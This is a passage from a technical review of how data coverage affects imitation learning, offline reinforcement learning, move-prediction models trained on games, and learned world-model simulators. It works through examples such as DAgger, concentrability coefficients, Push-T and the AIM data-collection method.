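Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a kart-racing game on a track with no barriers. A linear controller chose the steering from a shrunken image of the screen, and each iteration added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. Plain cloning fell off the track three or four times per lap and did not improve with more data, because one expert lap is much like another. After 15 iterations, the DAgger controller never fell off. Bagnell notes that the clone's error on new expert images was close to its training error, and that a linear controller is adequate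 for the track, so neither overfitting nor too simple a model explains the falls. The clone failed because its training data lacked examples of the places it ended up in.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The clone often got stuck against obstacles, where the expert never stood, and training on more of the expert's games didn't help. The policy trained with DAgger learned to free Mario, although its early datasets contained many near-identical examples of him stuck in one place. Letting the expert take some of the actions during data collection produced more varied examples and raised the average distance slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030 on levels about 4,250 long.

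The gain was much smaller in the task closest to move prediction, reading handwritten words one letter at a time with the previous letter as an extra input. Training with the correct previous letter gave 83.6% accuracy, and DAgger, which trained on the learner's own guesses, gave 85.5%. Ross and colleagues point out that earlier predictions affected only a small part of the input, since the learner still had an image of each letter. A model that receives only past moves has no such image to help it recover from earlier mistakes.

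### Coverage of one policy and of every policy

Offline reinforcement learning has its own measure of coverage, the concentrability coefficient. For a policy $\pi$ it is the largest ratio of the policy's visits to the dataset's,

$$C^\pi = \max_{s,a}\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)},$$

where $d^\pi(s,a)$ is the share of the policy's steps that consist of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $\mu(s,a)$ is the same share in the dataset. If a policy spends 20% of its steps on some state-action pair and the dataset spends 5%, the ratio is 4. If the dataset never contains the pair, the ratio is infinite.

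The five-by-five grid has 80 pairs of a cell and a legal move. An efficient driver who takes one fixed route of eight moves from corner to corner spends an eighth of the steps on each of eight pairs. A driver who shuttles between two adjacent cells off that route spends half of the steps on each of two pairs.

| Dataset | Efficient driver | Shuttling driver |
|---|---|---|
| Only the efficient route | 1 | infinite |
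| Half efficient route, half uniform | 1.8 | 80 |
| Uniform over all 80 pairs | 10 | 40 |

Uniform data are the worst of the three for learning about the efficient route, but they are the only sensible choice for learning about everything. On a long trip, a driver can spend at most half of the moves on any one pair, because returning to the cell takes another move. The coverage coefficient of the uniform data is therefore at most 40 for every policy.

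Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, showed that to match the best policy, a learner only needs data that cover that policy. Their pessimistic method estimates each action's value from the data, subtracts a penalty that shrinks as the action appears more often, and picks the action with the highest result. Suppose one action appears 10,000 times with an average reward of 0.7, and another appears once with a reward of 1. With a penalty of one over the square root of the count, the first scores 0.69 and the second 0, so the method picks the first, whereas comparing the averages alone would favor the second.

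When each decision stands alone, the method's shortfall in reward is of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{S(C^*-1)}{N}} + \frac{S}{N},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $N$ the number of records and $C^*$ the coefficient of the best policy. With 25 states and 10,000 records, this is 0.0025 for pure expert data ($C^* = 1$), about 0.05 for $C^* = 2$ and about 0.15 for $C^* = 10$. No method can do better in general, apart from constants and logarithms. For tasks of many steps the picture is similar, though Rashidinejad and colleagues leave a gap between what they can guarantee and what is possible when the data are close to expert but not quite.

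If there is only one state and the best action makes up more than half of the data, the learner can ignore the rewards and copy the most common action. If the best action makes up 80% of the data, the chance that a learner with 50 records picks the wrong action is below 0.00002. A network does the same kind of copying when it learns to rank an expert's favourite move first.

To evaluate any possible behaviour, a learner needs data that covers every policy. Suppose two cities are identical except for where one street leads. If no recorded driver takes that street, both cities produce the same record, and no method can determine what would happen to someone who took it. A pessimistic driver can avoid the street and still reach the destination efficiently, but a complete map has to show where the street leads.

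Rashidinejad and colleagues cite earlier experiments that fit this division. Methods that stay close to the recorded behaviour did better on near-expert data, while methods that learn a model of the environment did better on randomly collected data.

### Problems that coverage does not solve

These guarantees treat each state separately, so the amount of data they require grows with the number of states. Chess has far too many states for this, so a learner has to use a function, such as a neural network, that generalises from one state to another. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves that good coverage and a suitable function are still not enough. Some problems require a number of samples that grows as a power of the number of states, even if the coefficient is bounded for every policy and the learner's functions can represent the best policy's values exactly. Chen and Jiang had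 conjectured in 2019 that these two conditions were insufficient.

The proof concerns worst cases, and practical problems may have more helpful structure. Still, a coverage coefficient leaves out something important, which *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) illustrates with a three-stage task. In the first stage, the learner chooses between two actions, each leading to one of many intermediate states. In the second, the intermediate state leads to one of two final states. In the third, the learner collects a reward at that final state. The dataset contains separate samples from each stage, and its coverage coefficient for the best policy is only 2.

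Now suppose there are a billion intermediate states, spread evenly, and 1,000 samples from each stage. The chance that any intermediate state appears in the samples from both of the first two stages is only about one in a thousand. A learner can see where each first action leads and where other intermediate states go next, but the samples almost never include both steps for the same intermediate state. It can link the two stages only if it can tell which intermediate states behave alike. Even though every part of the best policy is well covered, the learner may be unable to tell which first action is better.

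Complete games and routes don't have this gap, because each one links its moves from beginning to end. A related gap appears when a model must combine the start of one game with the continuation of another. The model can do this only if it can identify that both games pass through the same state.

### Experiments on coverage and quality

The theory predicts that cloning does well on expert data and that reinforcement learning gains from wider data. Experiments mostly support this. *A Dataset Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning* uses both its count of unique state-action pairs and a measure of quality, the normalised average reward of the recorded runs. On high-quality datasets, cloning was competitive with the best offline methods.

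Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, found that offline reinforcement learning can outperform behavioral cloning even on expert data under some conditions, such as sparse rewards. Their tests included robot manipulation, mazes and Atari games. They also showed that offline reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy data from a poor policy can produce a better result than cloning an expert, especially in long tasks. This is possible because the learner can use rewards to work out which actions to avoid, whereas cloning the same data would copy the bad actions.

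Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022) used no expert data in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*. They let an agent explore without any reward, then labelled each recorded step with the reward it would have earned on a chosen task and trained a policy offline on the labelled data. Ordinary reinforcement learning, with no correction for being offline, matched or outperformed specialised offline methods. The exploration data is a rough counterpart of random legal play, because nobody collected it with the later task in mind.

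Coverage matters less for a pessimistic method. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) found that DQN, a standard method, was unreliable on narrow data even when the recorded rewards were high, and improved substantially when wider coverage was enforced. CQL, a pessimistic method, did not improve noticeably. DQN picks the action with the highest estimated value, so it can choose badly when the estimate for an action missing from the data is inflated. Some of the apparent need for coverage therefore comes from a weakness in one kind of algorithm.

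*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (2024) found that performance generally improved with state coverage, even as the recorded actions got worse. The main obstacle was often the policy's bad choices in states it met only at test time, rather than a failure to learn from poor examples. The paper recommends favouring coverage over quality, particularly around the states that a good policy will probably visit. *Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games* (2024) studied games in which each player responds to the average behaviour of a large population, and found that coverage predicted performance better than quality did, except for expert and fully random datasets.

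A more recent study, *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025), finds the same advantage for coverage in job scheduling, where a learner assigns tasks to machines so that the last task finishes as early as possible. Its explanation is that the reward at every step is exactly aligned with the final goal, and that every way of building a schedule takes the same number of steps. A random schedule is therefore a complete example with informative rewards throughout. A random chess game is much less useful for learning to win, because it may contain hardly any sensible play and the only reward comes at the end.

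According to the same study, coverage and quality together don't show whether a dataset has enough examples near the states that a good policy uses, so the study measures this local support separately. *Offline Reinforcement Learning Hands-On* describes a related shortage in data produced by a fixed rule, where each state comes with only one action and it is very hard to learn anything better than the rule. The exact shortest paths through Manhattan are data of this kind.

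### Where move prediction fits and where it doesn't

Next-token training on expert games is behaviour cloning, but compounding error can't explain why the tournament Othello network ranks an illegal move first about 5% of the time. Every history in that test comes from a recorded championship game, so the network's own mistakes never enter the input. The 5% corresponds to $\epsilon$, the error rate on the expert's states.

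The games the network played by following its own top predictions were all legal, so its errors did not compound there either. Errors begin to compound when something other than the model's own predictions pushes it away from familiar sequences, as the detours did in Othello and Manhattan.

The difference between covering one policy and covering all of them applies well to sequence models trained on games. A high legality rate on new games like those in the training data corresponds to matching one policy, and expert data are enough for that. Soundness has to hold against an opponent who may play any legal move, so it requires something much closer to coverage of every policy. A model trained on expert games can therefore have a high legality rate on similar games without being sound.

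But the coefficient is of little use here. If we count each history as its own state, then even with only five legal moves at each of fifty turns, an opponent who always plays the same game reaches its last position about $10^{35}$ times as often as random play does. A bound containing that number is too loose to be useful. The Othello network trained on random games must succeed by generalising from local patterns, and the theorems don't explain how.

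A move-prediction model also receives no reward. Broad data help in offline reinforcement learning because the reward lets a learner separate good actions from bad ones. Without a reward, wide coverage can teach the chess models trained on random games which moves are possible but not which are good, so they play like the random program that produced their data.

The theory also assumes that the learner observes the state. In a robot log, two visits to the same place count as two examples of that place, even if the robot arrived by different routes. A model that receives only the moves gets a different input for each route, and it must learn that both lead to the same state before it can combine what it learns from them. State coverage can therefore be perfect even when the data lacks the examples the model needs to track the state.

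DAgger alone doesn't remove this difficulty. Bagnell describes a small drone that learned through DAgger to fly through dense forest nearly as well as a human pilot. Many of its remaining crashes happened because it dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then flew sideways into it while avoiding the next one. The expert had labelled states the drone itself reached, but the controller had no memory of the tree. Bagnell suggests that adding memory would help most.

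A transformer has the full list of moves, so it could use such labels better than the drone did. Labels for legality would also be easy to generate, since a program that knows the rules can list the legal moves in any position. Balogh and Jelasity's training on all legal moves already uses such labels, but only in positions from the recorded games. The equivalent of DAgger would collect histories from the model's own play, including those in which Balogh and Jelasity's attacking program makes it fail, and add them to the training set with correct labels. Comparing the result with training on the same number of extra labels from ordinary games would show how much of the remaining error comes from missing histories.

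## Learned simulators: what expert demonstrations leave out

Roboticists rarely have a program that computes exactly what happens when an arm nudges a block, so they often train a network to predict it from recordings. An action-conditioned world model receives a state $s$ and an action $a$ and predicts the next state $s'$, often as a video frame. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes three uses for these models: comparing possible actions before a robot moves, training a policy on imagined experience, and evaluating a policy without running it on a real robot. Each use can involve actions that don't appear in the recordings.

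A learned simulator takes the action as input and predicts its consequence, whereas a move-list model has to predict the action itself. Every recorded step is therefore a direct example of how the world responds to an action. Expert recordings can still be poor training data, because they may let a simulator predict the next state without using the action.

### Predicting the next state without the action

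Suppose the recorded policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. A model that ignores the action can do no better than predict the average outcome,

$$p_\pi(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\, p(s' \mid s, a),$$

where $p(s' \mid s, a)$ is the true probability of the next state. If the expert always takes the same action in a given state, the sum has only one term, and the average outcome is the true one. Using the action then gains the model nothing.

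*AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can happen in Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot arm pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. When the arm is far from the block, experts nearly always move it closer. A model can therefore learn to predict that the arm will approach the block, whatever action is commanded. A model trained on Push-T did badly on Avoid-T, where the arm has to keep away from the block. The physics is the same and each position and action is familiar on its own, but many of the combinations are rare in the expert data. Across the benchmark's tasks, predictors that received the true state instead of images also did worse when the goal changed, so poor image processing can't be the only cause.

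In one example from *MiraBench* (2026), a robot fails to lift a milk carton in the recorded attempt, but a video model generates a clean, successful lift. *MiraBench* attributes this to training data that consisted mostly of successes.

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) propose a test for this kind of failure. They shuffle the actions among the examples in a batch and measure how much the prediction error rises. If the error hardly changes, the model's predictions hardly depend on the actions.

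### A ceiling on action sensitivity

Bateman, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization*, measure how much a model's predictions improve when it knows the action. Let $\hat{p}(s' \mid s, a)$ be the model's prediction and $\hat{p}_\pi(s' \mid s)$ its average over the actions that policy $\pi$ would take. The score is

$$\hat{I} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln \hat{p}(s' \mid s, a) - \ln \hat{p}_\pi(s' \mid s)\right],$$

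where the expectation covers the states, actions and outcomes used in the test. A model that ignores the action scores exactly zero, and one that confuses the effects of two actions can score below zero.

Their theorem states that this score can't exceed the mutual information between the action and the next state, given the current state:

$$\hat{I} \le I(A; S' \mid S) = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln p(s' \mid s, a) - \ln p_\pi(s' \mid s)\right].$$

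The proof turns the problem around and considers how well one could guess the action from the states before and after it. Let $q(a \mid s, s')$ be the correct probability for that guess and $\hat{q}(a \mid s, s')$ the probability that the model implies. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(s' \mid s, a)}{p_\pi(s' \mid s)} = \frac{q(a \mid s, s')}{\pi(a \mid s)},$$

and the same holds for the model with $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{q}$. When we subtract the model's score from the mutual information, $\pi$ cancels and leaves the expected value of $\ln(q/\hat{q})$. This is an average Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative.

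Suppose a robot at a junction can go left or right, and the two actions always lead to different places. The outcome then reveals which action was taken, so the mutual information between action and outcome equals the entropy of the expert's choice. The table also shows how many left turns a dataset would contain on average.

| Expert goes right | Ceiling on the score | Left turns in 150 visits | Left turns in 300,000 visits |
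|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 nats | 75 | 150,000 |
| 90% | 0.325 nats | 15 | 30,000 |
| 99% | 0.056 nats | 1.5 | 3,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The theorem limits the score a model can get when we test it on a given kind of behaviour, because the proof uses the same states and policy on both sides of the inequality. A model that knows both outcomes perfectly scores 0.056 nats on the 99% expert's choices and 0.693 on random ones, wherever its training data came from. Bateman and colleagues describe the theorem as a limit on any model trained on the data, but it doesn't rule out learning both outcomes from the 99% expert.

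For the training data, the mutual information is better read as the strength of the training signal, meaning the most that a model can lower its loss by using the action. This signal is about twelve times weaker with the 99% expert than with random choices, but the rare left turns still show where left leads, and more data will contain more of them. If the expert never goes left, collecting more of its demonstrations won't show where left leads.

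### The same expert with 2,000 times as many trajectories

Four Rooms is a grid world in which an agent turns and steps through connected rooms. It is small enough that Bateman and colleagues could test their models on every combination of state and action in five random layouts. A model trained on 150 expert trajectories predicted the expert's usual move almost regardless of the commanded action, while one trained on 300,000 trajectories from the same source followed the command nearly perfectly.

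The expert's behaviour was the same in both datasets, so the mutual information was too. The datasets differed in the number of unusual actions and the number of states in which they occurred. The experts in this study sampled their actions from a probability distribution, so they occasionally took an action other than the most likely one. One expert had an average entropy of 0.054. If that figure is in nats, this expert was about as predictable as the 99% expert in the table.

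Very large expert datasets can therefore work when the experts' rare deviations happen to add up to enough examples of everything. But adding routes did little to help the models trained on shortest paths through Manhattan, probably because none of those routes included a clearly bad turn.

Across datasets of different sizes in Four Rooms, the action score correlated almost perfectly with how faithfully a model simulated the environment ($r = 0.979$). However, an appendix describes the fidelity measure as weighted by action influence, so the two measures overlap by construction, which makes the correlation less striking.

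Random actions were the most efficient source of data in Four Rooms, but only when each episode began in a random state. When every episode began in the same place, random data did much worse, because the agent rarely got far from the starting room. Most of random data's advantage therefore came from state coverage. The same may be true of the random walks through Manhattan.

### Choosing which actions to try

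Bateman and colleagues' method, Action Influence Maximization (AIM), collects new data where the existing data show too little about what actions do. It rewards a step by

$$\ln \frac{q(a \mid s, s')}{\beta(a \mid s)} + \ln \frac{\rho(s)}{d(s)},$$

where $\beta$ is the policy in the data so far, $d(s)$ is how often the data visit state $s$, and $\rho(s)$ is how often the eventual tests will visit it. The first term favours rare actions with recognisable effects. At the junction with the 99% expert, going left earns $\ln(1/0.01)$, or about 4.6, and going right earns about 0.01. If both actions had the same effect, the outcome would say nothing about which one the robot took, and this term would average zero or less. The second term favours states that the tests will need and the data lack. Since the tests are usually unknown in advance, Bateman and colleagues treat all states as equally important.

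They estimate these quantities with neural networks and train a policy to earn the reward while staying fairly close to the behaviour already in the data. In Push-T, they began with about 3,000 expert episodes and collected five batches of 100, updating the reward after each batch.

The tests used runs from a weak imitator of the expert and from a policy trained to push the block away from the target. Over ten predicted steps in the imitator's runs, the model trained on 3,000 expert episodes and 500 AIM episodes predicted the arm's tip as well as one trained on 300,000 expert episodes, about 85 times as much data. On the push-away runs, it only approached the accuracy of a model trained on 19,000 expert episodes.

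The next table shows results from a harder test over 33 steps. Each score is the share of arm-tip and block pixels that the model reproduced correctly. In the "recovery" data, control alternates between the expert and a random walk, so the expert often has to recover from a poor position.

| Training episodes | Imitator: arm | Imitator: block | Push-away: arm | Push-away: block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
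| 3,000 expert | 0.267 | 0.322 | 0.297 | 0.190 |
| 300,000 expert | 0.275 | 0.400 | 0.332 | 0.282 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 AIM | 0.485 | 0.403 | 0.375 | 0.201 |
| 3,000 expert + 500 recovery | 0.272 | 0.378 | 0.314 | 0.216 |
| 3,000 recovery | 0.315 | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.276 |

A hundred times more expert data barely improved the model's predictions of the arm in the imitator's runs. The 85-fold reduction in episodes is therefore a less impressive measure of AIM, since any data that helped noticeably would match the larger expert set with far fewer episodes. Without any active collection, 3,000 recovery episodes also did better than 300,000 expert episodes on the arm in both tests and roughly matched them on the block. As on Yu and colleagues' grids, data containing mistakes followed by corrections was more useful than flawless data, at least for controlling the arm.

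The best source of data depends on the states in the test. AIM gave by far the largest gain for the arm in the imitator's runs. Those runs favour AIM because the imitator also learned from the expert, and AIM starts with the expert's data and explores nearby. On the push-away runs, training on the large expert set gave much better predictions of the block. Similarly, the coverage coefficients from offline reinforcement learning depend on the policy with which the data are compared.

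Adding data from random or curiosity-driven policies did little to improve control of the arm in Push-T, though it improved some other measures. Bateman and colleagues suggest that such data form "islands" far from the expert's behaviour, with too few examples in between for the model to connect them. This is plausible, but their experiments don't test it separately.

They also don't show that AIM works because of its mutual-information term. In the imitator's runs, the full method's arm score was 0.485, compared with 0.481 without that term and 0.483 without the term for rare states. All three versions stay close to existing behaviour, which may matter more than the exact reward. Bateman and colleagues also trained only one model for each dataset, so their margins of error don't include random variation between training runs.

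### Rollouts from a broader policy

If a robot policy already exists, recording attempts by an earlier version of it is a cheaper way to broaden the data. *Beyond Validation Loss* finds that, during training, a policy can become more reliable from some starting positions while losing the ability to succeed from others. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time from each of two starting positions, while another always succeeds from the first and never from the second. Both succeed 50% of the time on average, but with ten attempts from each position, the first policy will almost certainly succeed at least once from both, while the second will succeed from only one.

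In the comparison of 1,000 simulated episodes from an earlier policy with 1,000 from the final one, both simulators also learned from the same 200 demonstrations, and both sets of episodes included failures. The simulator with the broader data had only a small advantage. Its error when predicting two steps ahead was about 2.5% lower on a threading task (0.1033 compared with 0.1059) and about 1.2% lower on a task that involved putting away a mug (0.1275 compared with 0.1291).

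A version with a real robot gave a clearer result, using only 200 additional episodes from each policy. It tested both simulators on 100 episodes from intermediate versions of the policy. The simulator trained with the earlier policy's episodes scored 27.9 decibels for image accuracy, compared with 26.8 for the other, or about 22% less squared pixel error.

These comparisons measure prediction error only on behaviour that some version of the policy produced, so they don't test whether the simulator would respond correctly to an action that no version would take.

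### Getting more from the same recordings

A model can have low prediction error and still be bad at comparing actions. *AD-WM* (2026) addresses this by changing the training objective so that the action can be recovered from the model's prediction. On a cube-moving task, this raised the success rate from difficult starting positions to 52.0%, compared with 3.7% for a matched baseline. Fixing a weak training signal therefore doesn't always require new data. The objective can give more weight to a few unusual actions, but it can't supply the effects of actions that never appear in the data.

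Changing how often training uses each example can also help. In Hansen and Wang's dataset, which covers 210 tasks, the 20 largest tasks supply 26% of the frames and the 20 smallest supply 0.7%. Sampling every task equally reduced all three of their warning signs of false predictions. Hansen and Wang also used these signs to choose what to record in environments missing from the dataset, and adapted the model with as few as 50 new trajectories.

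### How far the comparison with move lists goes

A visual simulator receives an image of the current state, so its task is in one respect easier than a move-list model's. It may need a few earlier frames to infer what the image doesn't show, but it doesn't have to reconstruct a whole board from forty moves. The simulator experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether broad data helps a model treat different histories that reach the same state as equivalent.

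The bad-versus-illegal problem also takes a different form in a simulator, which has to predict what a command would lead to, not whether it is allowed. Expert data can leave both kinds of model without examples of unwise actions, but the simulator's error is to predict the wrong outcome.

For a move-list model, the closest equivalent to ignoring the action is ignoring past moves. In the exact shortest-path data from Manhattan, the origin and destination determine the whole route, unless several routes tie for shortest. A model could therefore predict each turn perfectly from the origin, the destination and the number of turns so far, without using the turns the driver actually took. After a detour, it would continue as if the driver had stayed on the route. On a random walk, each turn is unpredictable and changes which turns are possible later, so a model that ignored past turns would soon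 make serious errors.

This could explain why a single detour usually ruined the shortest-path models' routes. The position probe's 91% accuracy doesn't rule it out, because the origin, destination and number of turns also determine where the driver is on an undisturbed route. Researchers could check it with a version of Hansen and Wang's shuffling test, replacing one past turn with another legal one and measuring how much the model's forecast and the probe's reading change.
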